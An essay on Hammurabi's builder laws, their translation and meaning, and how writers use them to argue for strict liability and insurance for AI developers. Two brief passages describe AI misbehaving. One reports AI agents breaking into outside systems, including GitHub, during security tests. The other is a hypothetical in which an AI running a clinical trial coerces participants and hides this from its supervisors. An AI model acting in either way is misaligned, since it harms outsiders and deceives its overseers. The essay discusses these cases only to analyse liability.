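# Hammurabi's builder laws as a precedent for AI liability

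## What the builder laws say and what kind of liability they set

The Code of Hammurabi is a collection of 282 laws that Hammurabi, king of Babylon, issued toward the end of his reign, around 1750 BCE. Laws 229 to 233 set out what a builder owes when a house he built collapses or one of its walls buckles, with penalties ranging from repair at his own expense to death. Writers on software and artificial intelligence (AI) now cite these laws as the first rule of product liability, the law that makes producers liable for harm from defective products. They also cite them as a reason to make AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause.

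Hammurabi reigned from 1792 to 1750 BCE. His laws survive on a black stone stele about eight feet high, found in Persia in 1901. Horne, Johns and King, in *Code of Hammurabi, c. 1780 BCE*, suppose that a later conqueror had carried it there. The laws sit between a prologue and an epilogue in the king's own voice, and nearly all of them open a case with *šumma*, "if", and follow it with a ruling. In the first law, as given in *RIME 4.03.06.add21 (Laws of Hammurapi) composite (P464358)* from CDLI, an online library of cuneiform texts, a man accuses another of murder and cannot prove it, and the accuser "shall be killed". This law is typical in not stating the principle behind its ruling. Scholars also disagree about whether judges ever applied the collection, so anyone who wants to know what kind of liability the builder laws set has to work it out from the wording of the cases.

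Modern lawyers would sort such rules using three terms. Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. Negligence is liability that requires showing that the defendant took less than reasonable care. A defect is a fault in the thing itself, judged against the safety or soundness it should have had. Carelessness and defects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a careful factory can still make a faulty kettle. Product liability today is mainly strict liability for defects, so someone burned by the kettle must show that it was defective but not that anyone was careless.

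### The five laws

Martha Roth's *Law Collections from Mesopotamia and Asia Minor* (1997) translates Hammurabi's code into English, along with Sumerian, Assyrian and Hittite laws. A student exercise sheet, *Codex Hammurabi §§ 1-25, 229-233*, prints Roth's translation of the builder laws beside the original Akkadian.

Under law 229, if a builder puts up a house for a customer but "does not make his work sound", and the house collapses and kills the householder, "that builder shall be killed". If the collapse kills the householder's son, law 230 provides that "they shall kill a son of that builder". If it kills a slave, law 231 requires the builder to give the householder a slave of comparable value. Under law 232, the builder must replace any property the householder lost and, because he did not make the house sound, rebuild the house at his own expense. Under law 233, if the builder does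 not make the house "conform to specifications" and a wall buckles, he must make that wall sound "using his own silver", even if the house has not collapsed and no one has been harmed.

Law 233 reads differently in the older translation by L. W. King, which many websites still carry. In King's version, as Horne and colleagues reproduce it, the builder has "not yet completed" the house and the walls "seem toppling". That would be a rule about work in progress, with no reference to any standard the work should meet. Roth's translation makes it a rule about substandard work, finished or not. The Akkadian supports Roth's reading. The verb in law 233 appears to be the one that CDLI translates as "who arranges" in the prologue, where Hammurabi boasts of his care for the rites of the goddess Ishtar. Of the two meanings, only "put in proper order" fits both passages.

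Law 228, which comes just before the laws on the builder's liability, sets his pay. In King's translation, he receives two shekels of silver for each *sar* of a completed house, a sar being about 36 square metres. Real houses were not large. Westbrook (2005), in *Law in the Ancient World*, includes a division of an estate at Larsa, a city in southern Babylonia, from around the 19th century BCE, in which three brothers shared house property of a little under three sar. A builder would have earned about six shekels for a house of that size. Figures from the Assyriologist C. H. W. Johns, in Horne and colleagues, suggest that an average slave cost about twenty shekels. Replacing one dead slave would therefore have cost the builder about three times his fee, in addition to the cost of replacing damaged goods and rebuilding the house.

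If this three-sar house falls down, kills its owner and one of his slaves, and ruins the grain in the storeroom, law 229 requires the builder's death, law 231 requires him to provide a replacement slave, and law 232 requires him to replace the grain and rebuild the house. The laws do not specify who rebuilds once the builder is dead, or whether all the sanctions apply together or the gravest one replaces the others. They name the householder as the recipient of the replacement slave, but he is dead too, so presumably his heirs collect. Under law 12, when the seller of stolen goods has died, the buyer takes five times his claim from the seller's estate. A court could have treated a builder's estate in the same way, but the builder laws have no clause providing for this.

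The only victims the laws list are the householder, his son and his slave. They don't mention a wife, a daughter, a guest or a passer-by, or anyone who is injured but survives. They also set no time limit, so taken literally, a house-builder stays liable for as long as the house stands. This is odd because law 235, a few lines later, sets a limit for shipbuilders, who must take apart and remake a leaky boat if it suffers damage "during that same year". Although the laws say the offender "shall be killed", execution may not always have followed. Raymond Westbrook argued that in killing cases the victim's relatives could choose between carrying out the execution and accepting a ransom. David Ibbetson (2004) records this view in *Wrongs and Responsibility in Pre-Roman Law* without endorsing it.

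### A son for a son

Law 230 is an instance of talion, punishment that mirrors the injury, which here is the householder's loss. If the house collapses and kills his son, the builder's son is put to death, even if that son had no part in the building work. The code also does this under law 210, where a man who strikes a pregnant free woman and causes her death has his own daughter put to death. Johns reports a similar rule for a creditor whose cruelty kills a debtor's son in his keeping.

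In *The Laws of Eshnunna*, the legal historian Reuven Yaron (1988) points out that talion puts great weight on exactness, sometimes to a grotesque degree, and that an exact penalty is not always possible. Law 210 punishes a man by putting his daughter to death, but it does not provide for a man who has no daughter. Some scholars have suggested that he would be put to death himself, while Yaron thinks it equally possible that he would pay money. Law 230 likewise does not provide for a builder who has no son.

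The harshest parts of the builder laws, which rely on talion (punishment in kind), may have been fairly new when Hammurabi issued them. Yaron thinks fixed payments came before talion. The Sumerian laws of Ur-Nammu, several centuries older than Hammurabi's, set penalties for bodily injuries in silver, and Hammurabi may himself have introduced talion. The long-dominant view was that talion survived from a more primitive time. The commentators G. R. Driver and John Miles held that it was a fundamental principle of early law and that fixed payments only gradually replaced it.

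### Fault, defect or result

Law 229 contains the three-word phrase *šipiršu la udannin-ma*, which Roth translates as "does not make his work sound", Westbrook as "does not make his work strong", and King as "does not construct it properly". The builder is put to death if this condition is met, the house fell, and the owner died. The kind of liability the law sets depends on what sort of condition the phrase is.

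The condition that the builder did not make the house sound could be about his conduct, meaning that he did less than he should have, or about the house, meaning that it was unsound, whoever was to blame. It could also be no real condition, because any collapse would be proof that the house was not made sound.

These readings lead to different results for three builders whose houses collapse. The first skimps on the footings. The second builds as well as anyone could, but over a soft patch of ground that nobody could have detected. The third builds a perfectly good house, but ten years later the owner knocks out a supporting wall. If the law is about fault, only the first builder is liable. If it is about defects, the second is probably liable too, because a house that its site cannot carry is not sound, however careful he was. If the collapse alone decides, the third builder must also be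 put to death, even though the owner removed the wall.

Yaron takes the law to be about fault. He describes the builder laws as concerned with shoddy construction, and with the builder's liability where "his fault" has led to the death of an occupant. The grammar gives this reading some support, since the builder is the subject of the verb and the sentence describes his omission. Law 232 then repeats the omission as the reason he must rebuild. But Yaron makes this remark in passing, while explaining why a different law, on sagging walls, is not a close parallel, and he does not argue the point.

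The first argument for a defect reading comes from the same verb. Law 233 requires the builder to "make sound" the buckled wall, and the Akkadian is another form of *udannin*. There the verb can only refer to the physical state of the wall, since a builder who tries hard but leaves the wall leaning has not complied. It would be strange if the same verb meant taking care four laws earlier.

The drafters also used other words for carelessness in nearby laws. Ibbetson discusses laws 236 and 237, under which a boatman pays for a sunken boat if he was negligent (*egû*, to fail to do what one ought to do). Law 53 makes a farmer liable when his canal bank gives way because he was slack, literally because he "let his hand drop". Under law 227, two laws before the builder's death penalty, a barber who was deceived into removing a slave's identifying hairlock goes free once he swears that he did not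 do it knowingly. The builder laws provide no such oath and do not describe the builder with any word like *egû*.

That silence is only modest evidence of a deliberate choice. Yaron warns against treating every omission in the laws of Eshnunna, an older Babylonian-language collection, as a deliberate ruling, because nobody compiled them as a system. He thinks Hammurabi's code is more systematic but not comprehensive either. There is also the opposite risk of reading modern negligence into any Babylonian word with a similar meaning. Ibbetson faults Driver and Miles, who discussed negligence in the code at length, for relying too heavily on the English law of tort.

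The remaining possibility is that the builder was liable whenever the house collapsed, whatever the cause. Charles Horne took this view of the code's retaliatory punishments in general in 1915, and gave the builder as his example. In the commentary that Horne and colleagues reprint, he wrote that the punishments "take no note of excuses or explanations, but only of the fact". German-speaking legal historians call this *Erfolgshaftung*, liability for results. Horne overstated it for the code as a whole, as the barber's case shows, but he may have been closer to the truth about the builder. Under law 249, a man who hires an ox can escape liability by swearing that a god struck the animal dead, and a shepherd can do much the same when disease or a lion kills his animals. The builder laws have no similar exception for a house destroyed by an earthquake.

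Still, if the collapse alone made the builder liable, the scribes had no need to write the condition, let alone repeat it in law 232. Mesopotamian laws on wounding and killing also name an injury and a penalty and seldom mention intent. Ibbetson accepts that these laws start from the result, but he argues that this shows only that the drafters looked at the wrong from the victim's side, not that liability was absolute.

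The wording of the laws best supports the defect reading. Law 229 is strict in one sense, because it includes no test of how careful the builder was, but it makes him liable for a collapse only if his work was unsound. Yaron's reading differs only for a builder who took every care and still built an unsound house, a case the five laws do not mention. A Babylonian court may well have treated the collapse itself as proof of bad work, which would have brought the defect rule very close to liability for the result, but this is a guess about procedure that the text does not confirm.

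### The wall, the ox and the dog

The laws of Eshnunna offer a comparison for Hammurabi's builder laws. Eshnunna was a kingdom east of the Tigris that Hammurabi conquered late in his reign. Archaeologists found its laws in 1945 and 1947, on two tablets from a site on the edge of Baghdad. The Eshnunna laws are older than Hammurabi's, though nobody knows by how much.

Section 58 of the Eshnunna laws covers a sagging wall. In Yaron's account, the authorities of the ward, or city quarter, warn the wall's owner of the danger, but he does not strengthen it, and it falls and kills a free man. The ruling reads only "life", meaning a capital case, and then "decree of the king". The verb for what the owner failed to do, *udannin*, is also used in Hammurabi's law 229. But the Eshnunna rule makes the owner liable to the public at large, and only after an official warning, while Hammurabi's makes the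 builder liable to his customer's household without any warning. One could argue that a builder needs no warning about his own work because he knows how he built it. That would support Yaron's fault reading, but the argument does not appear in the laws.

Yaron leaves open whether a warned owner would escape liability if he had taken reasonable steps and the wall fell anyway. He leans toward thinking that the owner was liable for the result once the ward had warned him. Another legal historian, Richard Haase, preferred to allow the defence.

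Sections 53 to 57 cover oxen and dogs. When one ox gores another to death, the two owners divide the price of the living ox and the carcass of the dead one. If each ox was worth twelve shekels and the carcass sells for four, each owner gets eight shekels and loses four. The rule applies regardless of which ox started the fight or whether either owner was careless. Yaron suggests two possible reasons. The owners may be equally to blame or equally blameless, or it may be impossible to prove what happened in the field. The rule in Exodus 21:35 is almost identical.

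When an ox kills a person, by contrast, its owner pays only if the ox was known to gore, the ward authorities had told him so, and he failed to restrain it. He owes forty shekels for a free man and fifteen for a slave. The same amounts apply when a vicious dog kills someone.

Hammurabi's own ox laws work in much the same way. Law 250 allows no claim if an ox gores a man to death while passing through the streets. (King's version has somebody push the ox and kill it, another reason for caution with the older translation.) If the authorities had told the owner that his ox was a gorer and he neither dealt with its horns nor controlled it, he pays thirty shekels of silver for the death of a free man under law 251 and twenty for a slave under law 252. Under the same code, then, an ox's owner owes nothing for a first killing and silver after a warning, while a builder can be put to death, or have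 his son put to death, the first time an unsound house he built kills someone.

The same gap between things and animals exists at Eshnunna, where the owner of a wall that kills someone loses his life and the owner of an ox that kills someone pays forty shekels. Albrecht Goetze, who first edited the Eshnunna laws, thought the reason was that a sagging wall is a predictable danger and so always preventable, whereas animals are unpredictable and people around them ought to be careful. Haase likewise suspected that the victims of oxen were partly to blame. Yaron argues instead that a person who walks under the wall has less excuse than a person attacked by a loose dog, because the wall stays where it is and, after an official warning, the whole street probably knows about it.

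Yaron finds Martin David and Dieter Nörr's explanation more promising. They argue that an ox or a dog has a will of its own but a wall does not, so only the owner can be held responsible when a wall kills someone. Yaron objects that neither collection shows any sign of recognising an animal's will. Even in Exodus, stoning the ox to death does not clear its owner. The owner is liable because he was warned and did not prevent the death, whether an ox, a dog or a wall caused it.

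Yaron explains the rules by their origins, not by the nature of the things that kill. He thinks the ox rules, and probably the dog rules, grew out of the long practice of courts across the Near East, which is why such similar ones appear in Babylon and in Exodus. The wall rule, however, is labelled a royal decree. Yaron suspects that a particularly outrageous collapse led a king of Eshnunna to intervene, perhaps to punish that owner, and that scribes then recorded the ruling for later cases. This would also explain why section 58 sets no payment for a dead slave, since no slave had died in that collapse. This is conjecture, but it accounts for details that the other theories leave unexplained. It does not apply to Hammurabi's builder laws, because law 229 has no such label and law 231 does provide for the slave.

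## How software and AI essays use the laws, and whether their claims hold

Much of the builder laws' present fame is due to Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability and risk. His book *Skin in the Game* (2018) traces a line of moral rules "From Hammurabi to Kant". He had already made the argument with the philosopher Constantine Sandis in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013), which calls law 229 "the best risk-management rule ever".

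Their reason is that a builder always knows more than his client about where a house is weak. The foundation is the best place for him to cut corners, because he can hide the work there from the client and even from an inspector. He gets the saving at once, while the collapse may be decades away or may never come. Taleb and Sandis model this as a bet in which an operator takes a share of each period's profits until a bad enough result stops the payments. He keeps what he has already earned, so he does best from ventures that bring small, steady gains and carry the risk of a rare, enormous loss, and his record looks excellent until that loss arrives. In a talk at Google, Taleb (2019) gave the example of Robert Rubin, who he said received $120 million over ten years at Citibank and left the public to pay when the financial crisis came.

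Taleb proposes that anyone who creates a risk for others should bear some of it, which he calls having skin in the game. He expects this to make people more careful and to remove those who stay careless, as when a bad driver eventually crashes and stops endangering everyone else. Law 229 fits this idea well, but Law 230 fits it badly because it punishes the builder's son, who took no risk and earned no fee.

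Taleb and Sandis, who do not advocate execution, say the law is "not necessarily literal" and that money can replace the punishment. Their evidence is the Babylonian Talmud, where the rabbis ask how "an eye for an eye" could apply to an offender who is already blind. That discussion is about biblical law and took place some two thousand years after Hammurabi. Westbrook's view that a victim's family could accept a ransom is better support.

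A payment that replaces the death penalty may be too small to deter a builder from taking shortcuts. The builder of a three-sar house earned about six shekels. Suppose that shallower footings save him one shekel and add one chance in a hundred of a fatal collapse. The laws of Eshnunna set a payment of forty shekels for a free man killed by an ox known to gore. If the builder owes the same sum for a death and spends six more shekels on rebuilding, the shortcut adds less than half a shekel to his expected costs, so he still comes out ahead. Taleb and Sandis say only that the risk must be costly enough to be a disincentive. When a shortcut rarely causes a death, that could require a payment well above the usual sum for one. The death penalty deals with this problem crudely, but every modern admirer of the law drops it.

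### Whether anyone enforced the laws, and whether they worked

*The Code of Hammurabi*, an essay on Farnam Street, a popular website about decision-making, follows Taleb closely. It acknowledges that nobody has figures for how often Babylonian houses collapsed before or after the laws, or knows whether any builder was executed under them. It then argues that a Babylonian builder would have left the widest possible margin of safety, because people fear death above everything else.

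This is a guess, and the fixed fee in law 228 counts against it. If clients kept to that fee, a builder who paid for thicker walls could not charge more for them. John Lienhard raises a different objection in *Liability*, a short University of Houston radio essay on engineering. He puts deaths from structural failure at about one person in ten million each year, in a society that does not execute engineers, and thinks that savage penalties would only hold back invention. His figure shows that buildings can be very safe without the threat of execution, but not that the threat was useless in Babylon, because modern builders also have better materials and methods.

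A threat also has to be believable, and historians disagree about whether the Code was binding law. Peled (2019), in *Delict in the Law Compendia of Mesopotamia and Hatti*, notes that scholars debate whether collections like Hammurabi's were law codes or products of royal propaganda or scribal tradition. Macmillan's textbook *A History of Western Society* says that the Code may have recorded earlier judicial decisions, and that it is unknown whether courts had to follow it.

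Westbrook's teaching collection helps show why the scribal theory is attractive. It prints laws 229 to 231 just before a list of birth omens. In the omens, a child born without a right ear means the prince's days are at an end, and one born without a left ear means hard times are coming. Both the omens and the laws use "if" clauses that change one detail at a time. A scribe could have written the series of householder, son and slave in the same way, working through the possible victims whether or not such a case had ever come up.

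Babylonian kings could make law with immediate effect. Westbrook prints an edict of Ammi-ṣaduqa, a later king of Hammurabi's dynasty, that cancels certain loans. The lender's tablet "is broken", and he may not collect. The builder laws contain no such order about existing dealings.

Westbrook counts about 7,000 surviving legal records from the Old Babylonian period, which includes Hammurabi's reign. None of the essays that praise the builder laws cites a record of a court applying them. This is only weak evidence that courts ignored the laws, since most surviving tablets are private documents that families had reason to keep, such as sales, loans and divisions of estates. But without such a record, the essays can claim only that someone at the royal court thought it just for builders to answer for bad work. It is unknown whether builders worried about being punished under the laws.

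### From houses to software

*Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), a keynote at the Black Hat security conference, applied the laws to software four years before Taleb's book. Dan Geer, a computer security specialist, said people trust a professionally built house even if they have never met the builder because shoddy builders have faced an "or else" clause for more than 3,700 years, and he quoted law 229. He said the modern version is product liability, and that religion and software are the only products exempt from it.

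Geer's own proposal, written with Poul-Henning Kamp, is much milder. A vendor that supplies its complete source code, and lets customers disable any part they distrust, would owe only a refund. Every other vendor would be liable for whatever damage its software caused in normal use. For example, if a customer copied a supplier's documentation from a USB stick and the computer then joined a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, Geer would call the computer's operating system defective. Criminal law would still cover deliberate harm.

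Hammurabi's laws have no equivalent of the refund option, since they do not excuse a builder who lets the client inspect the footings. But the option does address Taleb's worry, because a vendor that opens its code has fewer places to hide a weakness.

Miessler (2018), in *What The Code of Hammurabi Can Teach Us About Hardware and Software*, credits Taleb with the idea and goes through the laws one at a time, half joking. In Miessler's version, law 228, on the builder's fee, is "how much you can charge for software", law 232 makes the vendor responsible for cleaning up, and law 235, on leaky boats, requires a year of free repairs. Miessler leaves out laws 230 and 231, on the son and the slave, which have no obvious software equivalent.

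His comment on law 233 is "Something something beta software", meaning a program released before it is finished. The comparison works only with King's translation, which describes an unfinished house. With Roth's translation, the closest match is a program that does not do what the contract promised. Customers can already bring that complaint under ordinary contract law, so the corrected translation makes law 233 less unusual and more useful to his argument.

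Miessler concedes that it is fairly easy to blame the builder of a house, because a building has few variables, while software is so complex that even its makers are surprised when it works. He expects this difference to matter less as software takes control of physical things that can kill people. A contributor to *Forget the Enigma Code; embrace the Hammurabi Code*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, was less hopeful. He imagined an Airbus crashing on its thousandth flight because a committee had changed the specification of a protocol, which a company in China had copied from one for remote-control lawnmowers. It is hard to say who the builder is in that case. The question doesn't arise in the Babylonian laws, which assume that one builder is answerable for the whole house.

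Miessler and Taleb also get the age of the laws wrong. Miessler calls the Code "the most ancient law that we know of", and Taleb calls the builder rule "the first law extant". The mistake dates from soon after the discovery of the stele, when scholars knew of no older collection and Johns (1903) published his translation as *The Oldest Code of Laws in the World*. Scholars have since found several older collections, and Peled dates the oldest of the main ones, the laws of Ur-Nammu, to about 2100 BCE.

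Farnam Street's phrase, "the earliest known construction laws", is more careful. It needs a small correction because the older Eshnunna rule on sagging walls also deals with unsafe buildings, though it makes the owner liable. The surviving copies of the two Sumerian collections, Ur-Nammu's and Lipit-Ishtar's, are broken, and Peled thinks they have lost a significant number of provisions. One of those could have dealt with builders. Hammurabi's laws are probably the oldest surviving rules on what a maker owes for defective work, but we can't know whether they were the first.

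### Negligence and ownership

Jovan Kurbalija, the founding director of DiploFoundation, which works on digital policy and diplomacy, applied the laws to AI in *From Hammurabi to ChatGPT* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), written for that February's AI summit in Paris. His main point is that AI needs hardly any new law. He argues that the law regulates relations among people, so courts never needed a "law of the horse", and existing rules on libel, discrimination and defective products already apply to the people behind an AI system. He does want to change Section 230, a 1996 American statute that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He compares it to letting Hammurabi's builder plead that "the house built itself".

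Hammurabi's Code fits this view poorly because it sets specific rules for particular trades and animals. It does have a law of the ox and, as Peled's survey notes, separate groups of laws for physicians, builders and boatmen. A supporter of a special AI statute could cite it just as easily.

Kurbalija also describes the rule as one about a builder's "negligence", which is not the best reading of the text. Digital Watch's *Ancient history can bring clarity to AI regulation and digital diplomacy*, a summary of the same article, omits that word and says that builders were responsible for damage caused by their work. The two descriptions give opposite answers on whether a careful developer is liable when its model injures someone. Neither mentions law 229's condition that the work be unsound.

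Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about accountability in 2026 after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside systems during security tests. In August, he proposed in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that every agent should have an owner who answers for what it does. In September, in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Martin (2026) asked the leading AI companies to stop making demands of others and to set out a realistic framework for legal accountability for agents in cyberspace. In the subtitle, he calls a "four-thousand year old legal principle" critical to the problem.

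Martin's August essay supports the principle with two comparisons that lead to different rules. He says parents are responsible when they fail to set boundaries for a small child and something goes wrong, which is liability for fault. He also says a military commander who sends robots into a building is responsible for the civilians they kill, even if the robots go "rogue", because the commander gave them their instructions. That is much closer to strict liability. An AI company that had set sensible boundaries would be liable under the second comparison but not the first.

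Martin also differs from the builder laws on who is liable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was running one of the tests with tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI when an agent breached GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Martin holds the institute responsible because it ran the operation. Under the builder laws, the obvious defendants would be the companies that made the models. Martin's ownership principle is closer to the Eshnunna rules, which hold the owner of a sagging wall or goring ox liable.

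### Where modern product liability came from

Geer treats the "or else" clause as continuous from Babylon to the present, and Kurbalija sees Hammurabi's principle echoed in Roman law and the Napoleonic Code. Business writers have drawn similar connections for decades. In *Product Liability*, Robertson, Mancusi-Ungaro and colleagues (1981) introduced an article on the product liability crisis by saying that the concept was not new and quoting two of Hammurabi's laws.

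However, the text was lost for most of that time. Elamite invaders took the stele to Susa, in what is now Iran, in the twelfth century BCE. Babylonian scribes went on copying the laws for centuries, but knowledge of cuneiform died out, and modern lawyers could not read the Code until after French archaeologists dug up the stele in the winter of 1901.

Ideas can spread without a text. Peled, following Westbrook, assumes some continuity of legal ideas, "however meagre", from the Near East through biblical, Greek and Roman law to modern Europe. The near-identical ox rules in Eshnunna and Exodus make at least the first step believable, but the essays identify no intermediate steps for the builder laws. Article 1792 of the Napoleonic Code of 1804 made architects and builders liable for ten years if a building perished through a defect in its construction or even in the ground beneath it. This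 is very close to the defect reading of law 229, but the drafters could not have read the stele, which was still buried.

The modern law of defective products has a shorter and better documented history. American courts in the nineteenth century followed *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842 about a mail-coach driver hurt when his coach broke down. As Bussani, Sebok and Infantino explain, the court held that contract law governed the coach builder's duties. The driver lost because he had no contract with the builder. Lawyers call this requirement of a contract "privity".

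In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wheel on a new car collapsed and injured the owner, who had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court allowed him to recover from the manufacturer. *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* retells the case as part of the traditional account of how products liability began, which the paper sets out to revise. Pushaw (2025) describes the ruling as the start of negligence claims against manufacturers. Even on the traditional account, it did not create strict liability.

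Strict liability came later, largely from California. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The court found for her by inferring negligence from the accident, but Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the maker should pay even without a finding of negligence. He argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the whole court adopted strict liability in a case about a home power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head.

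The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, then put the rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. That section makes the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product liable even after taking all possible care. *The Tort Revolution*, a dissertation on these changes, attributes them to Progressive judges of the 1950s and 1960s who had studied law in the 1920s. The European Community adopted its own no-fault liability rule for defective products in a 1985 directive. The strict rule has since weakened in America. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the Institute's 1998 restatement moved design defects to a test that weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

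The essays also miss that the builder laws cover only the customer's own losses. The cases from *Winterbottom* to *Greenman* were largely about people who had no contract with the maker, and the builder laws give such people no remedy. In this respect, Hammurabi's rule resembles the contract-based law that product liability replaced.

### What the analogy can still do

None of these writers is arguing a case in court, and an analogy can illustrate a principle without being its legal source. Taleb's point about hidden foundations would be just as good if he had made up the Babylonian builder. So a fair amount of what they claim still holds. The laws make it easy to see why someone who can't inspect a product might want its maker to have something to lose. They also show that makers' liability isn't a recent invention of American trial lawyers.

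The break in transmission even helps the argument for a precedent. If French drafters in 1804 and Californian judges in 1963 reached similar rules without copying Babylon, they may have been responding to the same problem, since buyers cannot see inside what they buy. That would be modest evidence that the rule meets a lasting need. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also counted the societies that managed without such a rule, and if we could exclude the "meagre" continuity that Peled assumes.

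These writers use the same few lines of Hammurabi's laws to illustrate different principles. Taleb uses them to illustrate personal exposure to loss, which he thinks private bargains can often secure without the state. Geer uses them to illustrate product liability, and Kurbalija negligence. The laws therefore cannot be used to decide which principle is right. All of these writers discard the execution of the builder's son, and they are right to do so, because they judge it unjust on grounds that have nothing to do with Babylon. The parts they keep need the same kind of independent justification.

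An argument for strict AI liability can also start from American tort law, which already imposes strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, looks to that law to determine who should pay when models go wrong.

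## Whether strict liability suits AI developers

Most of the cost of an AI accident may fall on strangers rather than on the company that trained the model. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, applies this remedy to AI in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that a tax would be the wrong tool because nobody can say how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds, whereas the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well understood, so a government can tax it. After an AI accident, however, investigators can often trace the harm to a particular system and the people behind it.

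Negligence law already makes developers pay for some accidents, but the victim has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a car crash. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large SUV or whether his trip was worth the danger to other people. By the same logic, a company that runs all the standard safety tests would probably owe nothing if a criminal got around its safeguards and used the model for a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work.

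Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its model causes whether or not it was careful. It therefore has a reason to consider every precaution, including ones that no court would think to ask about and ones that nobody has invented yet. It also has a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing a $500 million accident, and a $2 million precaution would cut that chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so a developer strictly liable for the full loss would spend $2 million to save $5 million. A court in a negligence case could also conclude that the precaution was worth taking if the victim's lawyers knew about it and had these figures. If they didn't, the developer could skip the precaution and pay no damages.

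The two rules also treat the remaining risk differently. Even with the precaution, the release carries an expected loss of $5 million. If the release would earn only $4 million, a strictly liable developer would hold it back. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for an accident, so the developer would go ahead with the release.

Strict liability also spares judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research, as both Weil and Porcaro point out.

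### When the developer cannot pay

All this assumes that the developer can pay for the harm. If it has only $100 million to lose, it loses that and the victims bear the rest. The precaution then saves the developer 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, but costs $2 million, so the developer does not take it. The precaution would be worth its cost to the developer only if it had more than $200 million to lose. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the damages it owes judgment-proof, and the threat of liability deters such a defendant too little. The largest AI accidents could make any company judgment-proof. Weil gives the example of a system that kills a million people. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt the company, it has no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

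Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to chatbots, is a smaller but real case. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 after families sued, saying that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million and the opening bid for its assets at $20 million. Anyone who still has a claim for damages may have to share what is left with the other creditors.

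The lawsuits' role in the bankruptcy is less clear. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The case therefore shows that an AI company can run out of money while people are suing it, but not that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy or that having little to lose had made the company careless. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that one of the suits also made claims against Google as the technology provider. Suing a richer company further up the supply chain, where there is one, partly gets around a developer's inability to pay.

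Compulsory insurance is a more general remedy. An insurer that had to cover the full $500 million would charge at least $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. Even a developer with $100 million to lose would then take the precaution, provided the insurer could check that it was in place. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy a policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy its model. A company that will never have to pay for an accident has little to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability.

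Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gives a further reason for insurance. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and a premium gives them someone else's estimate of those risks before anything goes wrong. Trout's model is nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable, up to a cap, for accidents that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. This liability would also be exclusive, so victims could not sue anyone else in the supply chain.

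Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a liability cap set well above the developer's own wealth, with insurance to match, would put more money at stake. In the example, a cap of $300 million would be enough to justify the precaution, which would then save the developer $3 million. Trout also expects insurers to act as inspectors, as they do in the nuclear industry. That industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a utility once ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive being fired.

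Weil rejects the cap. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should carry the risk of the worst accidents. Trout replies that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But if nobody knows how to make a system safe, doing less may be the only precaution available, and Weil thinks holding a model back is sometimes the responsible choice.

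Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victim lost, to address catastrophes that no insurer could cover. When a smaller accident reveals the larger risk, the developer would be charged for that risk too. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

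This award would be 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil acknowledges that American courts are wary of such high multiples and normally require proof of malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. He thinks state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. He was still calling for changes to the law in October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. A jury would also have to put a figure on a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate when they decide how strict to be, and before there is any failure to learn from.

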